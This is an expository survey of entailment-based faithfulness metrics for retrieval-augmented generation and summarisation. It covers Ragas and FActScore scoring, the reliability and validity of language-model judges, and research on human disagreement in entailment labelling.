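# Validity problems in entailment-based faithfulness metrics for grounded generation

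## What a faithfulness score is and how it is computed

Grounded generation means producing text that should be based on documents supplied with the request, called the source. A model does this when it summarises a news article. A search assistant does it when it retrieves passages and answers a question from them, which developers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, give two reasons for supplying a source: language models lack information about events after their training, and even the largest models have difficulty memorising facts that appear rarely in the training text.

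Grounding works only when the answer keeps to the source, and models regularly add or alter details. An answer is faithful if the source entails everything it states, meaning that a reader of the source would conclude that each statement is true. A faithfulness score is an automatic estimate of this property. One language model, the extractor, splits the answer into claims. A second model, the judge, checks each claim against the source, and the score is the share of claims that pass.

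Suppose a visitor asks about a local library and the system retrieves this notice: "The Harrow Street library opened in 1931. It does not open on Mondays. Its reading room has 40 seats." The system answers: "The Harrow Street library opened in 1931 and is open on Sundays. Its reading room has 60 seats."

### The three steps

Ragas is an open-source library for testing retrieval-based question answering, and its faithfulness metric is a common form of the procedure. The current documentation page, Ragas' *Faithfulness*, gives three steps: identify the claims in the answer, check whether each one follows from the source, and compute

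$$\text{faithfulness score} = \frac{\text{number of claims in the answer that the source supports}}{\text{total number of claims in the answer}}$$

For the library answer, an extractor would probably produce three claims, and a judge might return these verdicts:

| Claim | What the notice contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Harrow Street library opened in 1931. | The same statement | Supported |
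| The Harrow Street library is open on Sundays. | Only that it does not open on Mondays | Supported |
| The reading room has 60 seats. | 40 seats | Not supported |

Two of the three claims pass, so the score is 2/3, or about 0.67. The second verdict is debatable because a notice that singles out Monday suggests, but does not strictly entail, that the library opens on Sundays. A stricter judge would reject that claim, lowering the score to 0.33.

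In an example from the Ragas documentation, the source describes Albert Einstein as German-born and gives his birth date as 14 March 1879, while the answer places his birth in Germany on 20 March 1879. The extractor splits the answer into one claim about the place and one about the date. The judge marks the first as supported and the second as unsupported, so the answer scores 0.5. Ragas defines a response as faithful only if the source supports all of its claims, so a score of 0.5 or 0.67 means that the answer is unfaithful and estimates the share of its claims that the source supports.

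The original version used two prompts. The first gave the extractor the question and the answer and asked for one or more statements from each sentence. Including the question helps with an answer such as "in 1931", which means little alone. The second gave the judge the source and all the statements, and asked for a short explanation and then a yes or no for each. Es and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-16k for both steps. Developers can now choose other models, and for the second step the documentation also offers Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open, a small classifier trained to detect hallucinations. The method needs no reference answers, which is much of its appeal to a team with a new product and no labelled data.

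### From entailment classifiers to claim checking

Entailment-based scoring predates the use of prompts. By the late 2010s researchers had large collections of sentence pairs labeled for whether the first sentence entails the second, and classifiers that did well on them. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, applied five such classifiers to machine-written news summaries. They scored each summary sentence by the highest entailment probability that any single source sentence gave it, averaged these scores over the summary, and used the average to choose among alternative summaries of the same article. The classifiers' success on the labeled pairs did not carry over to summaries. In a sample where 42.1% of the summaries that the system ranked first were incorrect, the best classifier reduced the figure to 28.0%, but two others made it worse.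 Another, which had helped slightly on this sample, raised the error rate from 26% to 29% on new articles.

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, attributed part of the problem to comparing sentences in pairs, since a summary sentence may draw on several parts of an article. They trained a classifier, FactCC, to check each summary sentence against the whole article. They generated its training data from news sentences, paraphrasing some by translating them into another language and back, and introducing errors into others by negating them or swapping names, numbers and pronouns. On summaries the researchers had labelled by hand, FactCC reached 74% accuracy with both classes weighted equally. A similar classifier trained on ordinary entailment data reached 52%, close to guessing. *An Empirical Survey on Long Document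 Summarization* (2022) describes FactCC's score for a summary as the number of consistent sentences divided by the total number of sentences. Today's scores use the same fraction but count claims instead of sentences.

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) found evidence that entailment tracked human judgement. They had annotators mark unsupported words in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. An entailment classifier's scores had a moderate correlation of 0.431 with the human faithfulness labels, clearly better than the 0.197 for the best of the standard measures, which compare a summary's wording with that of a human-written one. The researchers also warned that the entailment measure is easy to game, because a document always entails its own first sentence.

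Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, got better results from entailment classifiers by splitting the source as well as the summary into sentences and combining the scores of the sentence pairs. They reached 74.4% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries) over six datasets. By early 2023, a trained classifier was no longer necessary. *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (2023) put the document and the summary into a prompt and asked the chatbot to answer yes or no on whether they were consistent.

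The sentence remained an awkward unit. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, counted 4.4 pieces of information in the average ChatGPT sentence and found that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Their unit was the atomic fact, a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. Checking such units separately gives an answer partial credit and shows where it departs from the evidence, as Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, explain. For an answer $y$ with atomic facts $A_y$ and a body of knowledge $C$, the FActScore is

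$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{I}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 for a supported fact and 0 otherwise. A system's score is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts that it does not decline to answer. Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: that support is "undebatable", that every fact matters equally, and that the pieces of information in $C$ neither conflict nor overlap. They chose biographies as the task and Wikipedia as $C$ because the assumptions hold reasonably well there. Even so, when two annotators labelled the same facts, they agreed on 96% of them for one system and only 88% for another.

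Human annotators split biographies of 183 people into facts and checked each one. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers, 71.5%. At about $4 per biography, this was too expensive to repeat for every new model, so the researchers automated it. InstructGPT splits the text into facts, a retriever finds Wikipedia passages, and a language model marks each fact true or false. They report an error rate below 2%, but this is the gap between the automatic and human scores for a whole system, so wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out. The error rate also depends on picking the right variant of the automatic method for each system. The variant that came within 1.4 points of the human score for InstructGPT and within 0.4 for ChatGPT missed by 9.9 points for PerplexityAI, the system closest to grounded generation.

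Ragas followed a few months later and computed the fraction against the passages a system had retrieved instead of against Wikipedia. In its first test, ChatGPT answered a question about each of 50 Wikipedia pages on recent events, once with the page's introduction and once without, and annotators chose the more faithful answer. The Ragas score picked the same answer in 95% of cases, compared with 72% when ChatGPT rated each answer from 0 to 10. This comparison was fairly easy, since ChatGPT wrote one of the two answers without seeing the page. The result shows that the score can distinguish an answer written with a source from one written without, but it is little evidence of whether 0.85 differs meaningfully from 0.80.

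FActScore measures factual precision, the share of a text's claims that an external body of knowledge supports, and much of the research on claim checking uses that setting. Findings about how text is split into claims should carry over fairly directly to checking against supplied documents, because the extractor doesn't use the evidence. Findings about verdicts need more care, since a FActScore verdict can also be wrong when the retriever misses the right Wikipedia passage.

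### Faithfulness and factual correctness

An answer is factually correct when its content is true of the world, whatever the source contains. Maynez and colleagues give an example of a correct but unfaithful summary. A BBC article about the London mayoral race did not mention the year, and one model's summary correctly placed the election in 2016, although nothing in the article supported that date. Wanner and colleagues use fiction to show that a claim can be faithful but false. A checker whose evidence is the detective stories will accept that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, although no such person ever lived there.

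In deployed systems, the second case usually comes from retrieval. Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, ran Ragas on questions about telecom standards with expert-written reference answers. When the system retrieved the right passage, faithfulness averaged 0.91 and factual correctness, which compares the answer with the reference, averaged 0.77. When it retrieved the wrong passage, factual correctness fell to 0.24 but faithfulness fell only to 0.71. A developer who tracked only faithfulness would have seen a modest drop even though the answers had lost most of their correct content.

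The two properties are easy to confuse. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026), a study of question answering about AI policy, used Ragas faithfulness to compare answering models and described it as measuring a model's ability "not to hallucinate and be truthful". The score measures at most the first of these, and only if hallucination means departing from the source. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* uses "faithfulness" in a different sense, for whether a model's written reasoning reflects what actually produced the output.

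### What the number has to be good for

Developers use the score mainly to choose between systems. The AI policy study scored its candidate models on 208 questions, with a 7-billion-parameter model as both extractor and judge. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) tested 450 configurations of a retrieval pipeline and measured faithfulness using Ragas, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. Leaderboards use related scores. Min and colleagues published an early one that ranked twelve language models and a set of human-written biographies by factual precision. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers also use the share of supported claims as a training reward, so that models learn to produce whatever raises it.

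All of these uses assume that the score is reliable and valid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) takes these terms from measurement theory in the social sciences. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or equivalent measurements give the same result. Validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is said to measure.

Levy and colleagues tested reliability by changing the judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-5.1, the absolute scores shifted, but the ranking of their four main configurations stayed the same. A third judge, Claude Opus 4.7, rescored 220 examples, and its scores correlated with GPT-5.1's at only 0.44. The researchers therefore base their main claims on rankings. That seems right, and it means that a single faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing which judge produced it.

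Better agreement between runs would not show that the scores are valid. A judge that accepts a claim whenever every word in it also occurs in the source would give the same scores on every run, but those scores would measure shared vocabulary. Given the library notice, it would accept "The reading room opened in 1931", which the notice does not support, because all of those words are there. It would reject "The library first opened its doors in 1931" because "first" and "doors" are missing.

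Language-model judges are less crude, but they can fail in a similar way. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on whether scientific claims overreach their evidence. This is close to the faithfulness question, although no system had to answer from documents. The judges kept their verdict in 94.5% of cases when an edit left the correct verdict unchanged, but changed it in only 31.9% of cases when an edit changed the correct verdict.

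The fault can also lie in the question given to the judge. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) concerns a system of cooperating AI agents. The study was meant to count falsehoods that an agent asserted, but the judge counted any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges reproduced the error under the original scoring of their labels. The size of the error varied with the treatment under study, so it biased the comparison, and more data would not have averaged it out.

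Error can enter a faithfulness score through the standard of support, the splitting of the answer into claims, the judge's verdicts and the arithmetic. The standard of support is the rule for what counts as entailed. In the library example, it determines whether a notice about Mondays supports a claim about Sundays. People disagree about such cases too, so a better judge model does not remove the problem. Splitting determines how many claims are scored. An extractor that also listed "Harrow Street has a library" and "The library has a reading room" would raise the score from 0.67 to 0.80, even though the answer had not changed. The judge can also misapply the standard. If it overlooked the difference between 40 and 60 seats, the score would be 1.0.

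The score weights every claim equally, although a visitor planning a Sunday trip cares far more about the opening days than about 1931. Omissions also don't lower the score, so an answer that gave only the founding date would score 1.0.

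## How often people disagree about entailment

Sensible readers can defend either verdict on the library's Sunday opening. Researchers have studied such cases since the mid-2000s in natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text. Their annotators usually choose among three labels: entailment if the text makes the statement true, contradiction if it makes it false, and neutral if it does neither. A faithfulness judge has only two verdicts, so it counts both contradiction and neutral as "not supported".

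### Two definitions of entailment

In formal logic, a text entails a statement if the statement is true in every possible world in which the text is true. NLI research uses a looser definition, which Ido Dagan and colleagues proposed in 2006. Under it, a text entails a statement if a person reading the text would typically infer that the statement is "most likely true", given ordinary knowledge of the language and the world.

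Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, showed 100 annotators a text about a person who "is gliding with a huge parachute attached to them" and the statement "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". The text does not entail the statement, because someone can glide under a parachute towards a power line. Fifty annotators chose entailment and 50 chose neutral, although the instructions reserved entailment for statements that were "definitely correct". Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because each annotator had passed an entry test on easy pairs and the researchers kept mixing in easy pairs to catch inattention. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, concluded that researchers very often cannot dismiss such disagreements as annotation noise.

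Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also recount an early dispute over the standard. Annie Zaenen and colleagues wanted a more precise definition that limited the use of world knowledge and separated what a text entails from what its writer merely implies. Christopher Manning replied that the task should feel natural to untrained people, since language systems have to model the inferences that people make in practice. The field never formally settled the argument, but the large datasets use Manning's approach. Grounded generation needs some of this looseness, because a summary that paraphrases and generalises would often fail a strictly logical test. However, the looseness also makes the correct verdict depend on inferences that vary between readers.

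### Whether more ratings or more context help

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 sentence pairs from each of five NLI datasets and showed each pair to 50 people recruited online. The raters moved a slider from "definitely not true" through a neutral middle to "definitely true". After the researchers removed unreliable raters and a few unusable pairs, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

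If disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair would scatter around one true value in a single bell curve. For each pair, the researchers fitted a single bell curve and a mixture model, which could use several curves, to about 29 of the ratings, then compared how well the two predicted ten ratings they had held back. Using held-back ratings matters because extra curves nearly always improve the fit to the ratings they were fitted to, while a cluster that arose by chance would not help predict other people's answers.

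Most pairs had a single cluster, but for 20% of pairs a second cluster held more than a fifth of the weight. Where the two models differed, the mixture usually made the better predictions. Asking more people therefore shows such a split more clearly but doesn't remove it. Raters divided, for example, over whether swatting something has to be forceful, and over whether "confess that" implies that the confession is true. The second question comes up in news summaries, such as when an article reports that a suspect confessed to starting a fire and the summary states that the suspect started it.

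Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether giving raters more context reduces disagreement about entailment, and found that disagreement increased. They took sentences from Wikipedia and made a statement from each by swapping one word for a related one. Raters saw the two words alone, the two sentences, or a whole paragraph followed by the statement. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, raters broadly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking, but when a paragraph described boating on a particular canal, one group saw a contradiction and a smaller group stayed neutral.

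Longer texts also take more effort to rate, which could raise the variance even if raters interpret them the same way. But fatigue should scatter ratings randomly, not split raters into two groups. The mixture model's advantage over the single curve, which measures this split, rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences and then stayed level at 0.22 for paragraphs. The researchers call this experiment exploratory, but it gives no reason to expect that readers of a whole source document will agree more than readers of single sentences.

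To build ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 pairs, using the three standard categories. The pairs came from two widely used datasets, SNLI (based on image captions) and MNLI (several genres of writing and speech). The researchers deliberately chose contested pairs, on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. The new majority label differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. These come to 3.8% and 5.1% of the full sets of about 10,000 pairs each, and both figures are minimums because the researchers did not relabel the rest.

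Some of these reversals show only that five labels were too few. Three of the original five annotators inferred that a woman wearing headphones was listening to music, but 93 of the next 100 chose neutral. The parachute pair also began with three of five votes for entailment, and 100 more votes left it tied. A separate panel of 100 people then labeled random samples of 200 pairs. Its majority matched the first panel's on 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MNLI pairs, so on contested MNLI pairs even a majority of 100 people changes about one time in seven when different people vote.

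Classifiers do badly on the pairs that people disagree about. Nie and colleagues sorted the pairs by how evenly the labels split and scored several models, including BERT and RoBERTa, against the majority label. Accuracy was about 0.9 where people agreed most and about 0.5 where they agreed least. These were the leading models of 2020, and current models are far stronger. A stronger model may match the majority more often, but on a pair that splits people 52 to 48, a competent person picked at random would match it only 52% of the time, so a judge's "error" on such a pair is weak evidence of how well it reads.

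### Disagreement on real claims

NLI pairs are short, and annotators or programs wrote most of the statements specifically for the datasets. *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) started from yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine. Annotators rewrote the questions as claims and then judged whether each section of a Wikipedia article supported a claim, refuted it or did neither. The dataset was published as AmbiFC. In one respect it is closer to a faithfulness check than FActScore is, because the annotators worked from a fixed passage and were told not to use outside knowledge. However, the claims did not come from a model's answer.

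| Labels that annotators gave to a section | Number of sections | Still a disagreement if the verdict is only "supported" or "not supported"? |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 63,201 | No |
| Supported and neutral | 20,366 | Yes |
| Refuted and neutral | 10,778 | No |
| Supported and refuted | 6,248 | Yes |

The three kinds of disagreement may overlap, since one section can receive all three labels. Depending on the overlap, annotators disagreed on between 28% and 37% of the sections. Reducing the labels to supported and not supported would still leave 71% of the recorded disagreements, which are between supported and another label.

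Even the agreement figure overstates how well the annotators agreed. Two annotators read every section, and three more read it only if the first two found evidence for or against the claim, so many of the unanimous sections are probably ones where two people found nothing relevant. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for full agreement, was 0.361 overall and 0.522 for article introductions, where relevant information is easier to find.

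Thorne and colleagues attribute the low figure partly to the difficulty of working out what the person asking wanted to know. In one example, the claim is that sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild, and the evidence is that the sweet kind has added basil. Whether the basil makes it a different sausage depends on why the person asked. Carelessness again explains little, since annotators had failed to follow the guidelines in 3.2% of the about 12,500 annotation tasks that the researchers checked by hand.

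### Why readers disagree

Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, examined 450 ChaosNLI pairs and 60 other MNLI pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. Five concern the meaning of the sentences, three concern gaps in the annotators' instructions, and two concern annotators' habits. The table lists seven of the ten, each with an example and its 100 ChaosNLI votes.

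| Origin | Cause | Example | Entailment / neutral / contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Loose relation between words | Technological advances come in waves, so advances in electronics do too | 82 / 17 / 1 |
| Meaning | Inference that is likely but uncertain | Sir James nods after someone calls a thing absurd, so he thinks it absurd | 63 / 35 / 2 |
| Meaning | Something a question takes for granted | "What changed?" followed by "Nothing changed" | 4 / 76 / 20 |
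| Instructions | Unclear whether two phrases refer to the same person | Nur Jahan's father served as Mughal Prime Minister, so her husband did | 24 / 45 / 31 |
| Instructions | Unclear time | Applicants cannot restrict a product's release after it is issued, so they cannot restrict it | 90 / 8 / 2 |
| Habits | Acceptance of a small addition | 58 percent of beds lie empty, so 58% are empty, "said the report" | 97 / 3 / 0 |
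| Habits | Reliance on shared words | Something sounds convincing in the mouths of townsfolk, so the townsfolk think it convincing | 68 / 27 / 5 |

Likely but uncertain inferences were the most common cause of disagreement, accounting on their own for 29% of the pairs in the first round of analysis. Word meaning accounted for 17%. The library's Sunday opening is an example of implicature, another of the ten categories. An implicature is a conclusion that a text suggests but that a further sentence, such as "It also closes on Sundays," could cancel. With model-written answers, people also disagree about how much outside knowledge may fill a gap in the source.

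Untrained readers can agree almost unanimously on a verdict that is wrong for a faithfulness check. In the example about hospital beds, 97 of 100 annotators accepted "said the report", although the text mentions no report. Jiang and de Marneffe point out that a generated summary containing those words would be inaccurate. Agreement among untrained readers is therefore not enough to validate a judge.

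Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, argue that ambiguity in the text is the most reliable sign of real differences in interpretation. Clearer instructions can usually resolve disagreements about time and reference, and a verdict based on shared wording instead of meaning is more likely to be a mistake. They propose that NLI systems first detect ambiguous pairs, then write out the possible readings and judge each one separately. The Sunday claim would then receive two verdicts, one for a reader who takes the notice to list every closing day and one for a reader who does not.

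### How much of the disagreement is error

Researchers have long differed over whether disagreement is informative or mainly noise or error, as *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) notes. Counting votes cannot settle this question, because a minority label may come from a defensible reading or from a misreading. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to tell the two apart by asking annotators for their reasons and then whether they still stood by them.

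Four annotators with training in computational linguistics labelled 500 MNLI pairs from ChaosNLI. They could give a pair more than one label but had to write a one-sentence explanation for each label, which produced 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, each annotator judged whether every explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it. This gave 7,732 judgments. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the people who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

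The annotators had assigned 878 distinct labels to the 500 pairs, and 129 of these (14.7%) turned out to be errors. They withdrew 20% of the entailment labels but only 6% of the neutral ones. This is a problem for faithfulness scores, which rise when a claim is judged "supported" (entailed).

According to one text, the price of newspaper preprints may be "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the statement to be judged is that they can cost as much as $5. One of the four annotators chose entailment, but in the second round all four rejected this, including that annotator. Two chose neutral because the text gives no upper limit, and all four accepted that. The fourth chose contradiction and later withdrew it, but two of the other three accepted the explanation for it.

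The share of labels counted as errors depends on who judges them. It was 15% when annotators reconsidered their own labels, and 27% when the researchers instead kept a label only if at least two of the other three annotators accepted an explanation for it. Relying on annotators' own second thoughts has weaknesses too. It misses a misreading that someone repeats a month later, and someone who sees a colleague's better argument may abandon a defensible view.

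Error therefore accounts for a substantial part of the disagreement, but not all of it. After the researchers removed every label that its own annotators had rejected, 749 labels remained for 500 pairs, an average of 1.5. Since a pair can have at most three labels, at least a quarter of the pairs must still have had two or more. People had already disagreed about these pairs, so the share would be lower for ordinary claims.

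### Difficult items and strict annotators

Disagreement that survives such checks can still have several sources. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate them with a model from psychology and survey research. They express the label that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ as

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the true label, $\beta_j$ is the item's difficulty, $\rho_i$ is the annotator's lasting habits, such as strictness, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is momentary error, such as from tiredness. Because labels are categories, the sum is a value on a hidden scale that determines the probability of a correct answer. The model so far assumes one truth per item. To allow for annotators with different but stable interpretations, the researchers replace $\mu_j$ with $\mu_j + \delta_{ij}$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is the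 difference between annotator $i$'s reading of the item and the shared one.

The remedy depends on why annotators disagree. If difficulty causes most of the disagreement, a developer can rewrite unclear items and take a majority vote. If annotators differ in strictness, they need training on shared examples. If they have real differences in interpretation, a majority vote does harm because it discards competent answers.

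Chew and colleagues applied the model to the second round of VariErr and estimated what determined whether a person accepted a label and its explanation. Acceptance averaged about 90% and varied about as much between checkers (a standard deviation of 1.08 on the model's log-odds scale) as between items (0.97). On these figures, an explanation that an average checker accepts about 90% of the time would be accepted 97% of the time by a checker one standard deviation more lenient and 77% of the time by one a standard deviation stricter. Similar differences in strictness between judge models would shift a faithfulness score even if each judge were consistent.

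The researchers also found that certain pairs of annotators tended to consistently accept or reject each other's reasoning, with a standard deviation of 0.48, and they concluded that the data fit individual truths better than one shared truth. That conclusion seems too strong. Their test for individual truths requires the variation between annotators, and between pairs of annotators, to be much larger than the variation between items, but the item variance is about four times the variance due to pairs. Differences in strictness may also reflect vague instructions more than rival interpretations, and four annotators are too few to estimate reliably how people in general differ.

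A second analysis offers some evidence that people stand by their reading of an ambiguous text even when others disagree. When an error meant departing from the consensus, the odds of one were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others. When it meant that annotators later rejected their own explanation, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items. Both results follow partly from the definition of ambiguity, however, since the researchers called an item ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it.

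### One label or a distribution

A single verdict on support is defensible for most claims, but competent readers remain divided on some even after careful checking. The most accurate description of such a claim is the share of readers who would accept it. Suppose half of careful readers think the notice supports Sunday opening, everyone accepts the founding date, and nobody accepts the 60 seats. The average share is 0.5, while a score that forces a single label on each claim gives either 0.67 or 0.33.

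One argument for keeping a single label is that some uses require a single decision. A system that removes unsupported claims from an answer must either keep a sentence or delete it, and Jiang and de Marneffe make the same point about fact-checking. They also show that a distribution of labels can be hard to interpret. The 63 votes for Sir James's agreement may come from people who all think it moderately likely. The votes on the product release may come from two groups with different times in mind, one certain that the statement is true and the other unsure. Even if the percentages were similar, the first case would call for more cautious wording and the second for a clarification.

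Label distributions also preserve mistakes, which made up at least 15% of the labels in VariErr. They are also expensive to collect. Nie and colleagues paid up to about $0.50 for ten labels, so 100 labels for one claim would cost up to about $5. A developer can avoid much of this by writing a stricter rule, such as requiring explicit support for every claim and always failing an invented attribution like "said the report". Zaenen's side of the old dispute is stronger here than in NLI generally, because a faithfulness check has a definite purpose and its instructions can state what that purpose requires.

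A stricter rule does not eliminate disagreement. AmbiFC's annotators were instructed to rely on the passage alone and still disagreed often. Jayaweera and Dorr report that human agreement on an early NLI dataset reached only 91% even after researchers had removed the problematic examples. FActScore's assumption that support is "undebatable" fails for claims on which people still disagree. If a benchmark keeps only the majority label, a judge that sides with 48 people against 52 receives the same penalty as one that confuses 40 seats with 60. Two judges could then differ in measured accuracy simply because one agrees with the majority more often on debatable claims.

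Pavlick and Kwiatkowski therefore recommend passing the uncertainty on to whoever uses the result, and scoring models on how well they predict the full distribution of human answers. More recently, *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes models trained on data that preserves disagreement as better at reflecting the range of human interpretations, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) warns against treating all disagreement as error. A model's confidence can't readily replace human votes. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that BERT's probabilities differed from the distribution of human ratings far more than chance would explain. They tested a 2019 classifier, so the comparison would need repeating with current judges.

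A workable compromise is to write the stricter rule, give one label wherever trained annotators agree under it, and report the contested claims separately. The library answer would then score between 0.33 and 0.67, and a reader could see that the whole range comes from one claim about Sundays. This may not require 100 annotators per claim. In VariErr, the judgments of three trained colleagues identified errors better than the votes of 100 crowd workers, with an average precision of 46.5% against 32.5%. The comparison favours the colleagues somewhat, because the same small group, with similar training, also supplied the reconsidered judgments that defined an error.

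## Disagreement over faithfulness labels and outside knowledge

Researchers test a faithfulness metric by comparing its output with human labels of model-written answers. The annotators must judge the same kinds of doubtful inference as annotators of sentence pairs, and their instructions often don't specify how much common knowledge an answer may add to its source.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* that benchmark labels are inconsistent because the guidelines rarely specify how far annotators may rely on what they already know. In their example, a news article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963 and had six of the jackets by 1986. A model's summary of the article states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. An annotator who knows that the Masters champion receives a green jacket will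 probably call the summary faithful, but one who doesn't know this cannot infer the titles from the jackets.

### The generic hearer

The widely used guidelines in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) count a statement as attributable to a passage if an imagined "generic hearer" would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, that the statement is true according to the passage. One example passage gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release of his first solo album in November 1968. It is natural to say that, according to the passage, Harrison was 25 when the album came out, although the passage never mentions his age.

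The test handles paraphrase and simple arithmetic well, but it is less helpful when hearers know different things. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a text lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a system states that the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but a hearer also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy, and Rashkin and colleagues note that such background knowledge may vary from person to person. In practice, each annotator has to guess what a generic hearer knows, and annotators with different knowledge, such as a golfer and a non-golfer, will guess differently.

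### VeriGray's decision tree

For their benchmark, VeriGray, Ding and colleagues replaced the imagined reader with a question that annotators can research. The question is whether a sentence follows from the source alone or only from the source together with knowledge of the outside world. They call the source document $D$ and the outside knowledge $E$, and assume the two don't conflict. $D$ also includes knowledge of the language itself, such as vocabulary, grammar and conventions of use.

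An annotator first checks whether the sentence contains any facts. If it doesn't, as with an offer of further help, it gets the label "no fact". Otherwise, the annotator asks whether the source entails it, whether the source contradicts it, and whether outside knowledge would supply any missing support. The answers lead to one of five labels.

| Label | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | The source entails the sentence, and every event, relation and state in the sentence has an equivalent in the source | The article gives the date of a jet's shooting-down and the day when officials opened its "black box", and the summary combines them |
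| Implicitly supported | The source entails the sentence, but part of the sentence has no equivalent in the source | The article describes two athletics championships, in 2007 and 2021, that went to their hosts without bidding, and the summary adds that 2021 was "not the first time" |
| Contradicting | The source entails that the sentence is false | The article has José Aldo making the eighth defence of his title, and the summary credits it to his challenger |
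| Out-dependent | The source alone does not entail the sentence, but the source and outside knowledge together do | The article mentions green jackets, and the summary mentions Masters titles |
| Fabricated | The source neither entails nor contradicts the sentence, and outside knowledge does not fill the gap | Five holes-in-one on one day equalled a record, and the summary credits one player with equalling it by scoring two |

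A sentence $s$ is out-dependent if $D \nvDash s$ but $(E \cup D) \vDash s$. It is ambiguous if the sentence or the source has several readings that lead to different labels. For example, one summary contains the sentence that a chemical plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source explicitly supports this sentence if 2007 is the date of the protests, but the sentence is fabricated if 2007 is the date of the move, so annotators record both labels.

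This scheme makes the green jacket much easier to label. A golfer and a non-golfer can agree that the article alone doesn't connect the jacket to the Masters and that a reliable web page does. Annotators had to cite such a page for every out-dependent label. The scheme still has to separate knowledge of the language from knowledge of the world. A reader who treats "green jacket" as an ordinary idiom for winning the Masters could argue that it is vocabulary and therefore part of $D$.

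### What VeriGray found

The articles and some of the summaries came from *FaithBench*, an earlier benchmark by Bao, Li and colleagues (2024). Ding and colleagues discarded the old labels, added new summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, and labelled each of the 2,044 sentences in the resulting 412 summaries. Averaged over the models, 61% of the sentences were explicitly supported, 13% implicitly supported, 15% contradicting or fabricated, and 9% out-dependent. Fewer than 1% were ambiguous.

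For GPT-5, about 6% of sentences were unfaithful and another 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous. Its share of unsupported sentences is therefore about 6% or 22%, depending on whether the out-dependent and ambiguous sentences count as unsupported. This gap is larger than the error rate the benchmark was designed to measure. DeepSeek-V3 also had 16% of its sentences in these two classes.

Ding and colleagues then gave several language models the definitions and asked them to label the sentences. On the clear cases alone, GPT-5 did best, with a balanced accuracy of 82.5%. Every model had low recall on the middle classes, finding only a small share of the out-dependent and ambiguous sentences. The models mostly labelled out-dependent sentences as supported, and the researchers suggest that a judge may not notice when it draws on its own memory. A judge that knows about the Masters may not flag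 that linking the jacket to the title takes outside knowledge. If so, switching to a more knowledgeable judge could raise faithfulness scores even if the answers stayed the same.

Letting GPT-5 search web pages made its out-dependent labels more precise but didn't help it find more of them. The search covered only pages that the annotators had collected for this purpose, so an open web search would probably help less. The judges were more useful on easy cases. GPT-5 with search labeled over 60% of sentences explicitly supported, and less than 4% of those were unfaithful. A developer could accept those labels and have people check the rest.

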